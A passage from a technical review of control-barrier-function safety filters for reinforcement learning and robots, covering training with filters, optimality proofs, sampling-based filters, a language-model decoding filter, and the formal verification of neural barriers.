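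On a real drone, a policy trained with the filter achieved a return of 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 263.5 for a policy with neither the filter nor a violation penalty. A policy trained with only the penalty reached 311.7 and flew more smoothly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the return that training eventually reaches.

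### Training with a filter and running without one

Some robots, such as humanoids, cannot easily run a filter because they have limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the filter only in training and aims for a policy that respects the barrier without it.

Yang and colleagues' filter uses a simplified model in which the action is a velocity v that directly moves a point such as the robot's centre or foot. A single barrier condition then has a closed-form solution, so the 4,096 parallel simulations aren't slowed by solving an optimisation problem. The formula is for continuous time, but they prove that the error from using it in discrete steps vanishes as the steps get shorter.

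They also add a barrier term to the reward,

min(ḣ + α(h), 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h under the proposed velocity v, and v_safe is the filtered velocity. The first part is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The rest is zero when the filter leaves the proposal alone and approaches −1 as the correction grows, so a single large correction cannot swamp the task reward through this part.

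In an ablation, a simulated robot crosses a square with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 test environments in which the robot reached the goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

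When tested without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward. It had experienced no collisions in training, so it did not learn to avoid actions that would cause one. The barrier reward makes the policy usable without a filter. It has a weight of 100 in this task, against 1 for the collision penalty. Training with the barrier reward alone worked almost as well as training with both, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7 against 87.6 per cent).

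The filter in training still prevents collisions while the policy learns, and both versions trained with it converged faster. But the policy does not fully learn to satisfy the constraint on its own. Switching off the filter raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

Yang and colleagues then moved their policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training or a filter. For obstacle avoidance, h is the robot's distance from a cylinder around the obstacle. The robot steered clear even when its velocity command pointed straight at the obstacle. For stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, chosen to keep the toe from hitting the riser. The robot climbed wooden and concrete stairs, including steps 30 centimetres high, although it could sense them only through its own movements.

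A policy without the barrier changes caught its feet on the high steps and stumbled. That comparison may not isolate the effect of the barrier changes, because the stair policy also had a new reward for lifting the foot and a penalty on foot force. Yang and colleagues show individual runs on the real robot but give no success rates.

### Differentiating through the filter

A filter is differentiable if one can compute how its output changes with the proposed action. Gradients can then pass through it during training as if it were another layer of the policy network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses such a filter to train a four-legged robot in simulation.

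Ju and colleagues learn the barrier from the robot's falls. They train a network to estimate whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps, using labels from recorded runs and a penalty for violating a barrier condition. Falls become rare as the policy improves, so they store them separately and keep replaying them to prevent the network from losing its ability to predict what leads to a fall. They train several of these networks and base the safety estimate on the most pessimistic ones.

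Let a be the gradient of the predicted safety with respect to the action. The barrier condition is then approximately a · u ≥ c for some number c. If the proposed action û falls short, the filter executes

u = û + (c − a · û) a / (‖a‖² + σ²/κ),

where σ is the disagreement among the networks and κ is a constant. When they agree, σ is zero and the correction removes the whole shortfall. When σ²/κ equals ‖a‖², it removes only half. This avoids large corrections based on an unreliable gradient, but it also weakens the filter in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need it most. The pessimistic safety estimate partly compensates by making the filter intervene sooner.

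Making the filter differentiable is not enough for the policy to learn the limit. When σ = 0, an active filter cancels any small change in û along a, so the executed action stays the same and the gradient in that direction is zero. The filter-only scheme in the wall example has this problem. Ju and colleagues therefore add an anticipation loss, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered one. This loss falls when the proposal itself moves towards the limit.

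The policies were trained on flat ground and tested on both flat and uneven ground, with action noise and sudden pushes. The proposed method had the highest success rates, followed by PPO with a neural barrier filter. PPO alone failed almost every time under frequent action noise. The noise is meant to imitate a poor policy, which suggests that it enters before the filter. If so, the filter can correct it, whereas PPO alone has no such protection. The pushes are a fairer test, and they produced the same ranking with smaller differences.

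The main ablation varies how far ahead the safety network predicts. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. A shorter horizon missed failures that take several steps to develop. At 50 steps, the predictions were harder to learn and too pessimistic on unfamiliar ground, so the filter intervened more often and the return fell. The ablation doesn't vary the anticipation loss, so the value of differentiating through the filter remains unclear.

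## Does safety have to cost performance?

Safety lowers the best possible return when the behaviour that earns the most reward passes through the failure set, as with the drone whose figure-eight extended beyond the permitted area. Every safe policy incurs this loss, with or without a filter. A filter can add a further loss by blocking safe actions that the task needs. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that this further loss is zero under ideal conditions.

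### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it acts only when an action could take the system out of the maximal safe set. In every state of that set, the filter must meet two conditions:

- Every action it outputs keeps the next state in the set, whatever random disturbances occur.
- It passes every proposed action with this property through unchanged.

Without disturbances and at λ = 1, the safety filter lets through the actions that are admissible for the maximal safe set. It can replace an unsafe action with any safe action, not just the nearest one.

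The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered environment the policy may propose any action, but the reward and the next state depend on the action that the filter outputs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train there without any information about the filter. The theorem has three parts:

1. If training starts in the maximal safe set, the system never leaves it, however bad the policy is.
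2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics, bounded rewards and a discount also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

The first part follows from the invariance argument for barrier functions. The second part holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards.

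The third part holds because every policy has some chance of failing from any state outside the maximal safe set. A policy that never fails can therefore use only actions that are certain to keep the system inside the set. The perfect filter allows all of these, so it excludes no safe policy.

It remains to show that the best return is the same in both settings. The best return V(x) from state x satisfies

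V(x) = max over u of [r(x, u) + γ E V(x′)],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and E V(x′) the expected best return from the next state. For safe policies, the maximum covers only the safe actions. In the filtered environment it covers all proposals, but each proposal is worth only as much as the action that the filter outputs.

Suppose that in some state a left turn is worth 5, a right turn 3 and going straight 9, but going straight could take the car out of the maximal safe set. If the filter replaces going straight with a right turn, the three proposals are worth 5, 3 and 3, so the maximum is 5, the value of the best safe action. It would still be 5 if the filter substituted a left turn. The equation for V is therefore the same with the filter as it is when only safe actions are allowed. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns in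 the two cases are equal.

In the same example, if the filter replaces driving on with a left turn, a policy that always proposes driving on earns as much as one that proposes the left turn itself. A policy can therefore be optimal even if the filter overrides it at every step. The theorem covers only lost return, so other measures of intrusiveness can stay high. It also requires the filter to stay on after training.

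### What an imperfect filter costs

The argument about the maximum holds for any fixed filter that outputs only admissible actions and leaves admissible proposals unchanged, even if the safe set isn't maximal. The best return in the filtered environment then equals the best return among policies that use only admissible actions. Once a policy has trained fully with such a filter, any return still lost to the filter is due entirely to the safe actions it excludes.

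Whether enlarging the safe set can reduce performance depends on λ. At λ = 1, every action that was admissible stays admissible, so the best return from any state in the old set cannot fall, even if the overrides take more squared effort. Below λ = 1, a larger set can exclude useful actions, so even a fully trained policy may get a lower return.

A small example separates the effect of a conservative filter from the effect of training without one. A robot can reach its goal in three steps through a narrow gap or in seven steps by a detour. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot tries to enter the gap, the filter blocks it and makes it wait in front. The last column describes a policy that was trained without a penalty for failure and before the filter was added.

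| Situation | Best safe policy | Policy trained with the filter | Policy trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap safe, perfect filter | −2.97 | −2.97 | −2.97 |
| Gap safe, conservative filter blocks it | −2.97 | −6.79 | −100 |
| Gap unsafe, perfect filter | −6.79 | −6.79 | −100 |

In the middle row, the conservative filter rules out the best safe policy, so the best that training can find is the detour. The policy trained without the filter does far worse, because it proposes entering the gap, waits, and repeats this forever. The last row shows that this can happen with a perfect filter too, because the policy never learned the detour.

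Oh and colleagues write that the policy can train "entirely agnostic to the safety filter", meaning that the learning algorithm needs no information about the filter. The filter still has to correct the policy's actions during training.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the maximal safe set is known. It can be computed exactly only for systems with a handful of state variables, and every approximation either excludes some safe actions or allows some unsafe ones. The set may even be empty. If disturbances are normally distributed, for example, an extreme one may be able to cause failure from any state, in which case no policy can rule out failure.

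The filter must also stay the same throughout training. In joint training, the barrier improves along with the policy. This changes the environment, so the convergence result no longer applies directly. Finally, the theorem describes the limit of training and doesn't cover how long training takes. The convergence results that Oh and colleagues carry over include one for Q-learning with a table of values, but large neural networks generally have no such guarantee.

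### A robot car in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues test the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agent is a robot car with two separately driven wheels. In the Goal task, it earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed goal, and it must avoid four pillars and the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The car has 72 sensor readings in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, too many for grid-based reachability, so the experiments use approximate filters.

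Both filters rely on a fallback policy trained with reinforcement learning to avoid failure. The value-based filter uses a network that predicts whether the fallback can keep the car safe. The roll-out filter simulates the proposed action and then the fallback for up to 100 steps. It accepts the action if the car slows almost to a stop without a collision, since a stopped car stays safe.

The comparison includes constrained policy optimization (CPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also trains the filtered policies. When SAC runs without a filter, each violation ends the episode, so the car earns no further reward. Each method ran five times.

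The roll-out filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC, and CPO needed much more training to catch up. On Circle, the policy trained with the roll-out filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than the others, even after CPO trained for longer. Oh and colleagues suggest that it learned faster because the filter kept exploration away from the wall, so more of the data came from useful driving.

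These results are consistent with the theorem but test it only weakly. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars, so the safety constraint probably lowers the best possible return only slightly in either task. The higher return on Circle also cannot follow from the theorem, because an unfiltered policy could choose the same safe actions, so its best possible return is at least as high. The difference must come from how well each method trained in the time available.

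The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. It excludes the fallback policy's earlier training, which took two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal policy and 150,000 for the Circle policy. The filter doesn't depend on the task reward, so a team could train it once and reuse it for many tasks. Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's threshold after looking at its returns and violations, which biases the results somewhat in that filter's favour.

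### The cost of correcting one step at a time

Training with the filter lets a policy learn to account for it. If the nominal policy is fixed, neither it nor the filter plans ahead, and even if each override is as small as possible, the total can be large, as it was for the stronger of the two brakes. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues try to reduce this total in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*.

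They measure the summed squared deviation, which they call cumulative intervention cost. Let J(x) be the smallest cumulative cost that any sequence of admissible actions can achieve from state x onwards. If an admissible action u leads to the state x′, then

e(x, u) = ‖u − û‖² + J(x′) − J(x) ≥ 0,

where û is the nominal action. The quantity e is the avoidable cost of choosing u, the amount by which the total exceeds the minimum even if every later action is the best one. It is zero when u is itself the best choice. This is a Bellman equation, like the one for V above, but for the cost of overrides instead of reward.

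J is usually too hard to compute, so Autenrieb and colleagues train a network W to approximate it. Insisting that the estimated avoidable cost be zero could rule out every admissible action wherever W is inaccurate. They therefore soften this requirement and charge a penalty for breaking it. In their experiment, the filter chooses the action in K(x) that minimises

‖u − û‖² + 20 max(0, e_W(x, u))²,

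where e_W is the avoidable cost calculated with W in place of J. The general method can also leave small avoidable costs unpenalised.

The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so the filter cannot violate it in exchange for a penalty. An inaccurate W can waste effort but cannot cause the filter to accept an inadmissible action. The filter also has a solution whenever the standard filter does.

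In one plotted run, the nominal action was admissible at the start, so the standard filter did not change it. Taking that action raised the estimated future cost by 2.04. The new filter made an early correction with a cost of 0.72, which lowered the estimated future cost by 0.70, so the estimated avoidable cost was close to zero.

Adding up the steps gives a check on the whole run. The cost of each step is at most the fall in W during that step plus any positive estimated avoidable cost. The falls in W add up to the difference between its first and last values, so

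total cost ≤ W(first state) − W(last state) + sum of the positive estimated avoidable costs.

In the plotted run, this bound was 100.67, the actual cost was 93.6, and the standard filter's cost was 218.0. The bound can be computed only after the run, so it does not guarantee in advance that the new filter will do better.

### A quadrotor between two obstacles

The simulation uses a simplified quadrotor with three position and three velocity variables. The quadrotor starts about 14 metres from its goal and must avoid two spheres with radii of 2.0 and 1.8 metres. The nominal controller steers towards the goal and ignores the spheres. Each run lasts 90 steps of 0.15 seconds, and all the filters use the same barrier conditions with λ = 0.2.

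Autenrieb and colleagues trained W on estimates of the remaining cost, which an offline optimiser computed for 7,619 states from 800 training starts. They used another 40 starts to choose the penalty weight and 100 more for testing. The table includes a filter guided by an estimate of task cost that ignores the obstacles, and another filter that plans 15 steps ahead each time.

| Filter | Mean cumulative cost | Saving | Mean computing time per step |
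|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 200.5 | – | 0.31 ms |
| Guided by task cost | 188.8 | 5.8% | 0.50 ms |
| Learned intervention cost | 101.3 | 49.5% | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 58.2% | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter reduced performance less than the standard one in every test. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, cut the performance loss by 50.6 and 49.2 per cent. Planning ahead cut it further but took over seven times as long to compute.

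In the plotted run, the learned filter also reduced the largest squared override from about 14.0 to 10.6, even though the standard filter is meant to reduce the size of each override. It increased the smallest distance to an obstacle from 6 to 22 centimetres.

It is unclear how much the learned filter improves task performance. With every filter, the quadrotor stayed safe and reached the goal in all 100 tests. However, it counted as reaching the goal if it was within half a metre of it and nearly at rest at the end of the 13.5-second run, so a filter could delay it by several seconds and still pass. Autenrieb and colleagues report no task reward or arrival times, and lower squared effort does not imply a faster journey, as the example of the two brakes showed.

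The learned cost is also less reusable than a barrier because it measures deviations from a particular nominal controller's actions. A new nominal policy would need a new W to keep the benefit, though the barrier would still keep the system safe. All the training and test runs also used the same two obstacles, so they don't show whether the learned cost works with others. If the nominal policy can be retrained, training it with the filter and the actual task reward optimizes performance more directly.

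### A bound on needless overrides

A perfect filter intervenes only when necessary, but it is hard to tell how close an approximate filter comes to this. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, propose a filter with a statistical bound on needless overrides. It extends the fallback idea from one manoeuvre to hundreds of random ones.

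At each step, the filter predicts the state that the nominal action would lead to, then simulates N random sequences of future actions from that state. If at least one sequence avoids failure over the whole horizon, the filter accepts the nominal action and stores the safest sequence as a backup. Otherwise, it executes the next action of the stored backup. If every sampled sequence ends in a state where the system can remain safe, such as a standstill, and the filter accepts the first action, the system stays safe indefinitely.

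Park and colleagues call the filter ε-restrictive if it intervenes only when the probability of drawing a safe sequence is at most ε. They prove that this holds with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula requires 757 samples. Such a bound exists because, if more than a tenth of all sequences were safe, the probability that N independent draws would all miss them would be below 0.9^N. By this calculation, 350 samples are enough for the same confidence.

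However, the bound concerns the share of sampled sequences that are safe, not whether a safe one exists. If the only escape is a precise manoeuvre that random sampling almost never finds, the filter may override a safe action and still satisfy the bound. The bound is also easy to satisfy with a poor sampling method, because it draws few safe sequences. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the sampling distribution and so is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

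Their experiment shows how much the sampling distribution matters. A robot has to pass between obstacles, but its nominal controller ignores them when planning a route to the goal. One filter samples sequences from several clusters that the algorithm keeps apart, so the samples can include routes on both sides of an obstacle. The other samples from a single bell-shaped distribution, which tends to concentrate on one route.

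Park and colleagues fixed the robot's speed and heading and counted the grid positions at which each filter intervened. With ε = 0.1, the clustered filter intervened at 4,672 positions and the single-distribution filter at 5,730. At any position where either filter had intervened, fewer than 0.4 per cent of further samples were safe, far below the permitted 10 per cent. Yet the single-distribution filter must have intervened needlessly at no fewer than 1,058 positions, because the clustered filter found a safe sequence there. In a full run, the robot reached its goal with the clustered filter but got stuck with the single-distribution filter.

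Using better samples helped much more than adding samples. Raising the number of samples, N, from 379 to 7,569 reduced the clustered filter's interventions by less than 4 per cent.

A second experiment applies the clustered filter to a learned policy for cars at a crossing without traffic lights. In 100 test cases each for three, four and five cars, the policy alone caused 4, 12 and 15 collisions. The filter prevented all of them but intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five cars, at least 23 of the 38 cases would have ended without a collision even without the filter. Park and colleagues don't report how much these interventions delayed the cars.

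### A language model as the nominal policy

The same filter can act on a language model, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, let h be a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the text is, and remove every token that would make h fall too fast. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. A smaller λ makes the condition at each step stricter. With the model Llama 3 and a single prompt, the filter rejected an average of 210 tokens per 30-token text at λ = 1, 138 at λ = 0.8 and 162 at λ = 0.3. The stricter conditions led to fewer rejections, perhaps because they kept the text away from the boundary. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), where the same researchers used 50 prompts, stricter conditions did not consistently reduce rejections. The count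 fell from 368 at λ = 1 to 299 at λ = 0.8, but rose to 469 at λ = 0.6 and about 10,500 at λ = 0, where the text often became unnatural. These counts include rejected tokens that the model might never have chosen, so they overstate how much the filter changed the text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) tunes a filter's threshold to limit how often it intervenes in a text that would have been safe without it.

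## How far can a learned barrier be trusted?

The invariance proof requires every state in the safe set to have an action that satisfies the barrier condition. An engineer who derives h from a formula can prove that such an action exists, but a network fitted to data may violate the condition in states missing from the data. Yang and Sibai describe this as the trade-off of neural barriers, which scale to larger systems but lose the correctness guarantee.

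The effect of an error depends on whether it concerns the current state or the next one. Suppose λ = 0.5 and h is 1 in the current state, so the next state needs h ≥ 0.5. If an action leads to a state where h is really 0.45 but the network predicts 0.55, the filter accepts an action it should block. If the two numbers are swapped, it overrides an acceptable action. An error about the current state has the opposite effect. Predicting 0.8 instead of 1 lowers the requirement for the next state to 0.4, which loosens the filter. The worst error is a positive prediction for a state from which failure is unavoidable, because the filter then treats that state as safe.

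Test runs can't rule out such errors. After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and that limit holds only for starting states drawn in the same way. The aircraft barrier that Squires and colleagues trained allowed a few collisions despite its margin of three standard deviations.

### Between the samples

A proof has to cover the states between the samples, and a Lipschitz bound is the simplest way to reach them. Let q(x) be the slack in the barrier condition under the best available action,

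q(x) = max over u of h(f(x, u)) − (1 − λ) h(x).

The condition holds wherever q is at least zero. Suppose the state is a position on a line of length 2, the samples are 0.1 apart, and q is at least 0.02 at all 21 of them. If q can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it could be as low as 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 halfway between two samples, so the condition could fail there even though it holds at every sample.

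With samples 0.04 apart, q cannot fall below 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, so 51 samples are enough for the proof. Alternatively, the designer can keep the 21 samples and retrain h until q is at least 0.05 at each. If the network is so jagged that q can change by 10 per unit of distance, the spacing must shrink to 0.004, which takes 501 samples.

The bound must also be a true upper limit on the rate of change. The steepest change between recorded samples can underestimate that limit, so a designer who uses it may appear to prove a condition that does not hold.

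### A barrier made of triangles

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) builds the Lipschitz margin into training. Strong and colleagues record single steps of a system from many sampled states, with several actions at each, and join neighbouring samples into triangles. Their h is linear on each triangle, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if positive and zero otherwise, can represent the same function. But they optimise the corner values directly, which lets them impose hard constraints instead of penalties.

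In the sign convention used here, some recorded action at each corner x must lead to a next state x′ with

h(x′) > γ h(x) + bLc.

Here b limits the slope of h, c is the longest side of the triangle, and L limits how far apart two next states can be, relative to the distance between the states they came from. Inside the safe set, γ corresponds to 1 − λ, and the optimiser chooses a separate value of γ for each triangle.

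The term bLc extends the barrier condition from the corners of a triangle to the states between them. In the experiments, all corners of a triangle share one action. Any other state in the triangle is at most c from each corner, so under that action its next state is at most Lc from each corner's next state. The value of h at its next state is therefore at most bLc lower than at each corner's, and the condition at the corners already includes this margin. Since h is linear on the triangle, averaging the corner conditions gives the barrier condition for that state.

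The constraint multiplies two unknowns, γ and h, so the problem is nonconvex. The algorithm instead solves a series of convex problems, each replacing the product with a conservative bound near the current solution. It first allows constraint violations and reduces them to zero, then tries to enlarge the safe set by raising h at the corners still outside it. The result is a local optimum, and the safe set can be empty.

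A vehicle moving along a line illustrates how the margin can reduce performance. Its action u is its velocity, so its position p changes according to p′ = p + 0.1u. There is a wall at p = 0, and h = p, so b = L = 1. With λ = 0.5 and samples 0.05 apart, the vehicle must satisfy u > 0.5 − 5p, compared with u ≥ −5p without the margin. At p = 0.2, the margin lowers the speed limit toward the wall from 1 to 0.5. At p = 0.1 or closer, the vehicle has to back away, even though standing still would be safe.

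If the vehicle's top speed is only 0.4, the method cannot certify any safe set for it. At the boundary, the vehicle would have to retreat by more than 0.05 in one step, but it can move only 0.04. Moving the boundary away from the wall doesn't help, because the same requirement applies there. Only spacing the samples more closely helps. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only sets whose boundary states move strictly inwards.

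They test it on three systems, all with two state variables.

| System | Recorded steps | Iterations to a first valid barrier | Further iterations to enlarge the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no action | 441 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Linear, one action | 9,261 | 10 | 13 |
| Nonlinear, no action | 10,201 | 12 | 66 |

One iteration typically took between 1 and 110 seconds, depending on the amount of data. Strong and colleagues plot the certified sets but don't give their areas. On the nonlinear system, the certified set is larger than the biggest disc that a simple Lyapunov function certifies. On the linear system with an action, the certified set comes close to the maximal safe set, which by the printed equations covers about 85 per cent of the permitted square.

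The linear systems are easy cases because they bring any two states closer together at every step. A sampled state on the boundary has to move inwards by at least Lc. This margin is about 0.05 in the linear tests and about 0.11 in the nonlinear test, where the samples are three times closer together but L is 4.05 instead of 0.58. The value 4.05 comes from the worst part of the square. The nonlinear system also contracts near the origin, so a separate L for each triangle would shrink the margin there.

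Because the margin depends on each triangle's size, the method can restrict dense sampling to where it is necessary. In the one test of this idea, however, it ended with 453 recorded steps, slightly more than the 441 on the uniform grid. Standard triangulation also becomes hard for systems with more than six dimensions, although recent algorithms handle up to 17.

The theorem also has a gap at the edge of the sampled region. The proof relies on the slope limit b, but h jumps to a negative constant outside the region. A counterexample is the region from 0 to 1 with samples at both ends, h = 1 throughout, and the dynamics x′ = 1 + 0.2x(1 − x). Both samples move to 1, which is inside the region, and every stated condition holds with b = 0 and γ = 0.5, but the state 0.5 moves to 1.05, which is outside. Requiring h to be at most zero along the region's edge would close the gap. The linear tests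 are unaffected, because there the next state of any point in a triangle lies between those of the corners.

### Checking every piece of a network

Other researchers train a ReLU network in the usual way and then check it exactly. The network is linear on each region of states where the same units are active, so its gradient is constant there. By Nagumo's theorem, invariance depends only on the regions that meet the boundary h = 0. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, list these regions and solve an optimisation problem on each to look for a boundary state where no allowed action keeps h from falling.

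Verification also has to cover the kinks where regions meet. One example is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose safe set is a diamond, with the dynamics ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂. If u is unlimited, every flat side of the diamond passes the check. But near the top corner (0, 1), u must be at most about −5 on the right side and at least about 5 on the left. At the corner itself, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever u is, so the system leaves the safe set. Random sampling would almost never hit that point.

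Earlier checks tested h together with one policy, so they can reject a valid barrier. In an obstacle-avoidance test, one such check rejected a barrier because the nominal policy made h fall at a rate of 1.30 in one state. But h rises slightly in that state with no steering, so a filter could have replaced the policy's action. Zhang and colleagues check only whether there is an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition, so their result holds for any nominal policy behind the filter.

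A check of the boundary proves that some policy can stay in the safe set, but not that every state inside the set has an action that satisfies a filter limiting how fast the system approaches the boundary. Suppose h = x, so the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 2, a current carries the system towards the boundary at a rate of at least 4 whatever action it takes, but the current reverses before the boundary. The set is invariant, but a filter that requires ḣ ≥ −h allows a rate of at most 2 at x = 2, so no action is admissible there.

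Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, reduce the number of checks needed at the kinks. If n regions meet at a point, the 2023 method has to examine up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them, whereas theirs checks each region separately. They also point out that the 2023 guarantee holds only if the solver finds the best solution to every nonconvex problem, which standard solvers often fail to do. Their method verifies a barrier with a solver that accounts for numerical error, and it can also prove that a barrier is invalid. It covers only systems without a free action, so the policy has to be built into the dynamics.

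| Check | State variables | Units per hidden layer | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, obstacle avoidance | 3 | 64 | 3.3 hours | valid |
| Zhang and colleagues, spacecraft | 6 | 32 | 3.9 hours | valid |
| Zhang and colleagues, eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 16 | 35 seconds | valid |
| Ren and colleagues, linear system | 4 | 24 | 6.3 hours | invalid |
| Ren and colleagues, nonlinear system | 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | valid |
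| Ren and colleagues, nonlinear system | 6 | 12 | 8.6 hours | invalid |

Ren and colleagues checked 24 trained networks and found that seven were not valid barriers. Their largest system in 2025 had six state variables, no more than the 2023 spacecraft. The F-16 barrier that So and colleagues learned has 16 state variables, and nobody has checked it this way.

Training can make a barrier easier to verify. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) add a training penalty that reduces the number of linear regions at the boundary, and report much faster verification with no loss in barrier quality.

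### Splitting regions and collecting counterexamples

Networks with smooth units have no flat pieces to list, so a verifier can instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the slack q over a region of states. If the bound is positive, the region is verified. If not, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

The function q(x) = x² − x + 0.3 has a minimum of 0.05 for x between 0 and 1. Bounding x² and −x separately gives 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to show that q is positive, and repeatedly halving the interval takes 15 pieces to make every bound positive. A linear bound on x² makes splitting unnecessary. Since x² is never less than x − 0.25, q is at least 0.05 on the whole interval.

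*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) calculates such linear bounds for h, its gradient and the dynamics, and combines them into a bound on the barrier condition. The method accounts for limits on the action and checks the whole safe set, not only its boundary. On two benchmarks, it verified networks with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the general-purpose solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds to verify, and dReal timed out on it.

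A barrier that only just satisfies the condition takes the longest to verify, because the verifier has to split regions most finely where h or the slack is close to zero. Network size mattered less. The hardest case had only two layers of 64 units but needed 36 minutes and three million regions.

When the upper bound on the slack is negative somewhere, the verifier has found a counterexample. In counterexample-guided training, the designer adds that state to the training data, retrains the network and runs the verifier again, repeating this until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. The loop may never end, because a correction in one place can break the condition in another. CRABS follows the same pattern but searches for the worst violations without a verifier, so a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist.

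Training can also use the bounds directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that processes tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. Its bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can improve the guaranteed worst case over a region instead of the values at individual points. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) passes whole sets of states through the network during training, which removes the separate cycle of training and verification.

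### When the machine differs from the model

An exact check of h proves a statement about the model's equations, and the machine may not follow them. Suppose the proof assumes that a vehicle can brake at 0.5 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 0.4 m/s². The filter lets the vehicle approach a wall at 1 m/s and brakes when it is one metre away. The vehicle now needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Verifying h more precisely would not prevent this collision, because the error is in the assumed braking rate.

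The designer can assume the weaker brake from the start, but the safe set is then smaller. Among states up to two metres from the wall with approach speeds up to 1 m/s, the safe set covers 83 per cent if the design assumes braking at 0.5 m/s², 79 per cent at 0.4 and 67 per cent at 0.25. The states removed by assuming a weaker brake are unavailable to the vehicle even on a dry road.

A proof that a barrier is safe can be meaningless if it ignores limits on the action. Zhang and colleagues show that if the action is unlimited and affects the system equally in every state, a linear region passes the invariance check automatically as long as the action changes h there. Almost any function would then pass in its linear regions, including one that requires impossible braking. Their method and that of Vertovec and colleagues both accept action limits, but these must match what the real actuator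 can do, including when it is worn or overheated.

The method of Strong and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because steps recorded on the machine already reflect its real behaviour. But their theorem assumes the recordings are exact. If each recorded next state may be wrong by up to δ, adding bδ to the margin would cover the error. For the vehicle on a line with samples 0.05 apart, an error of 0.02 tightens the limit from u > 0.5 − 5p to u > 0.7 − 5p. The vehicle then has to back away whenever it is within 0.14 of the wall, instead of within 0.1.

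These margins add up even when the worst cases never occur together. In the two-variable example that Robey and colleagues fully certified, the safe set covers at most 24 per cent of the failure-free disc of radius 1. Part of that loss comes from where the expert went rather than from the margins.
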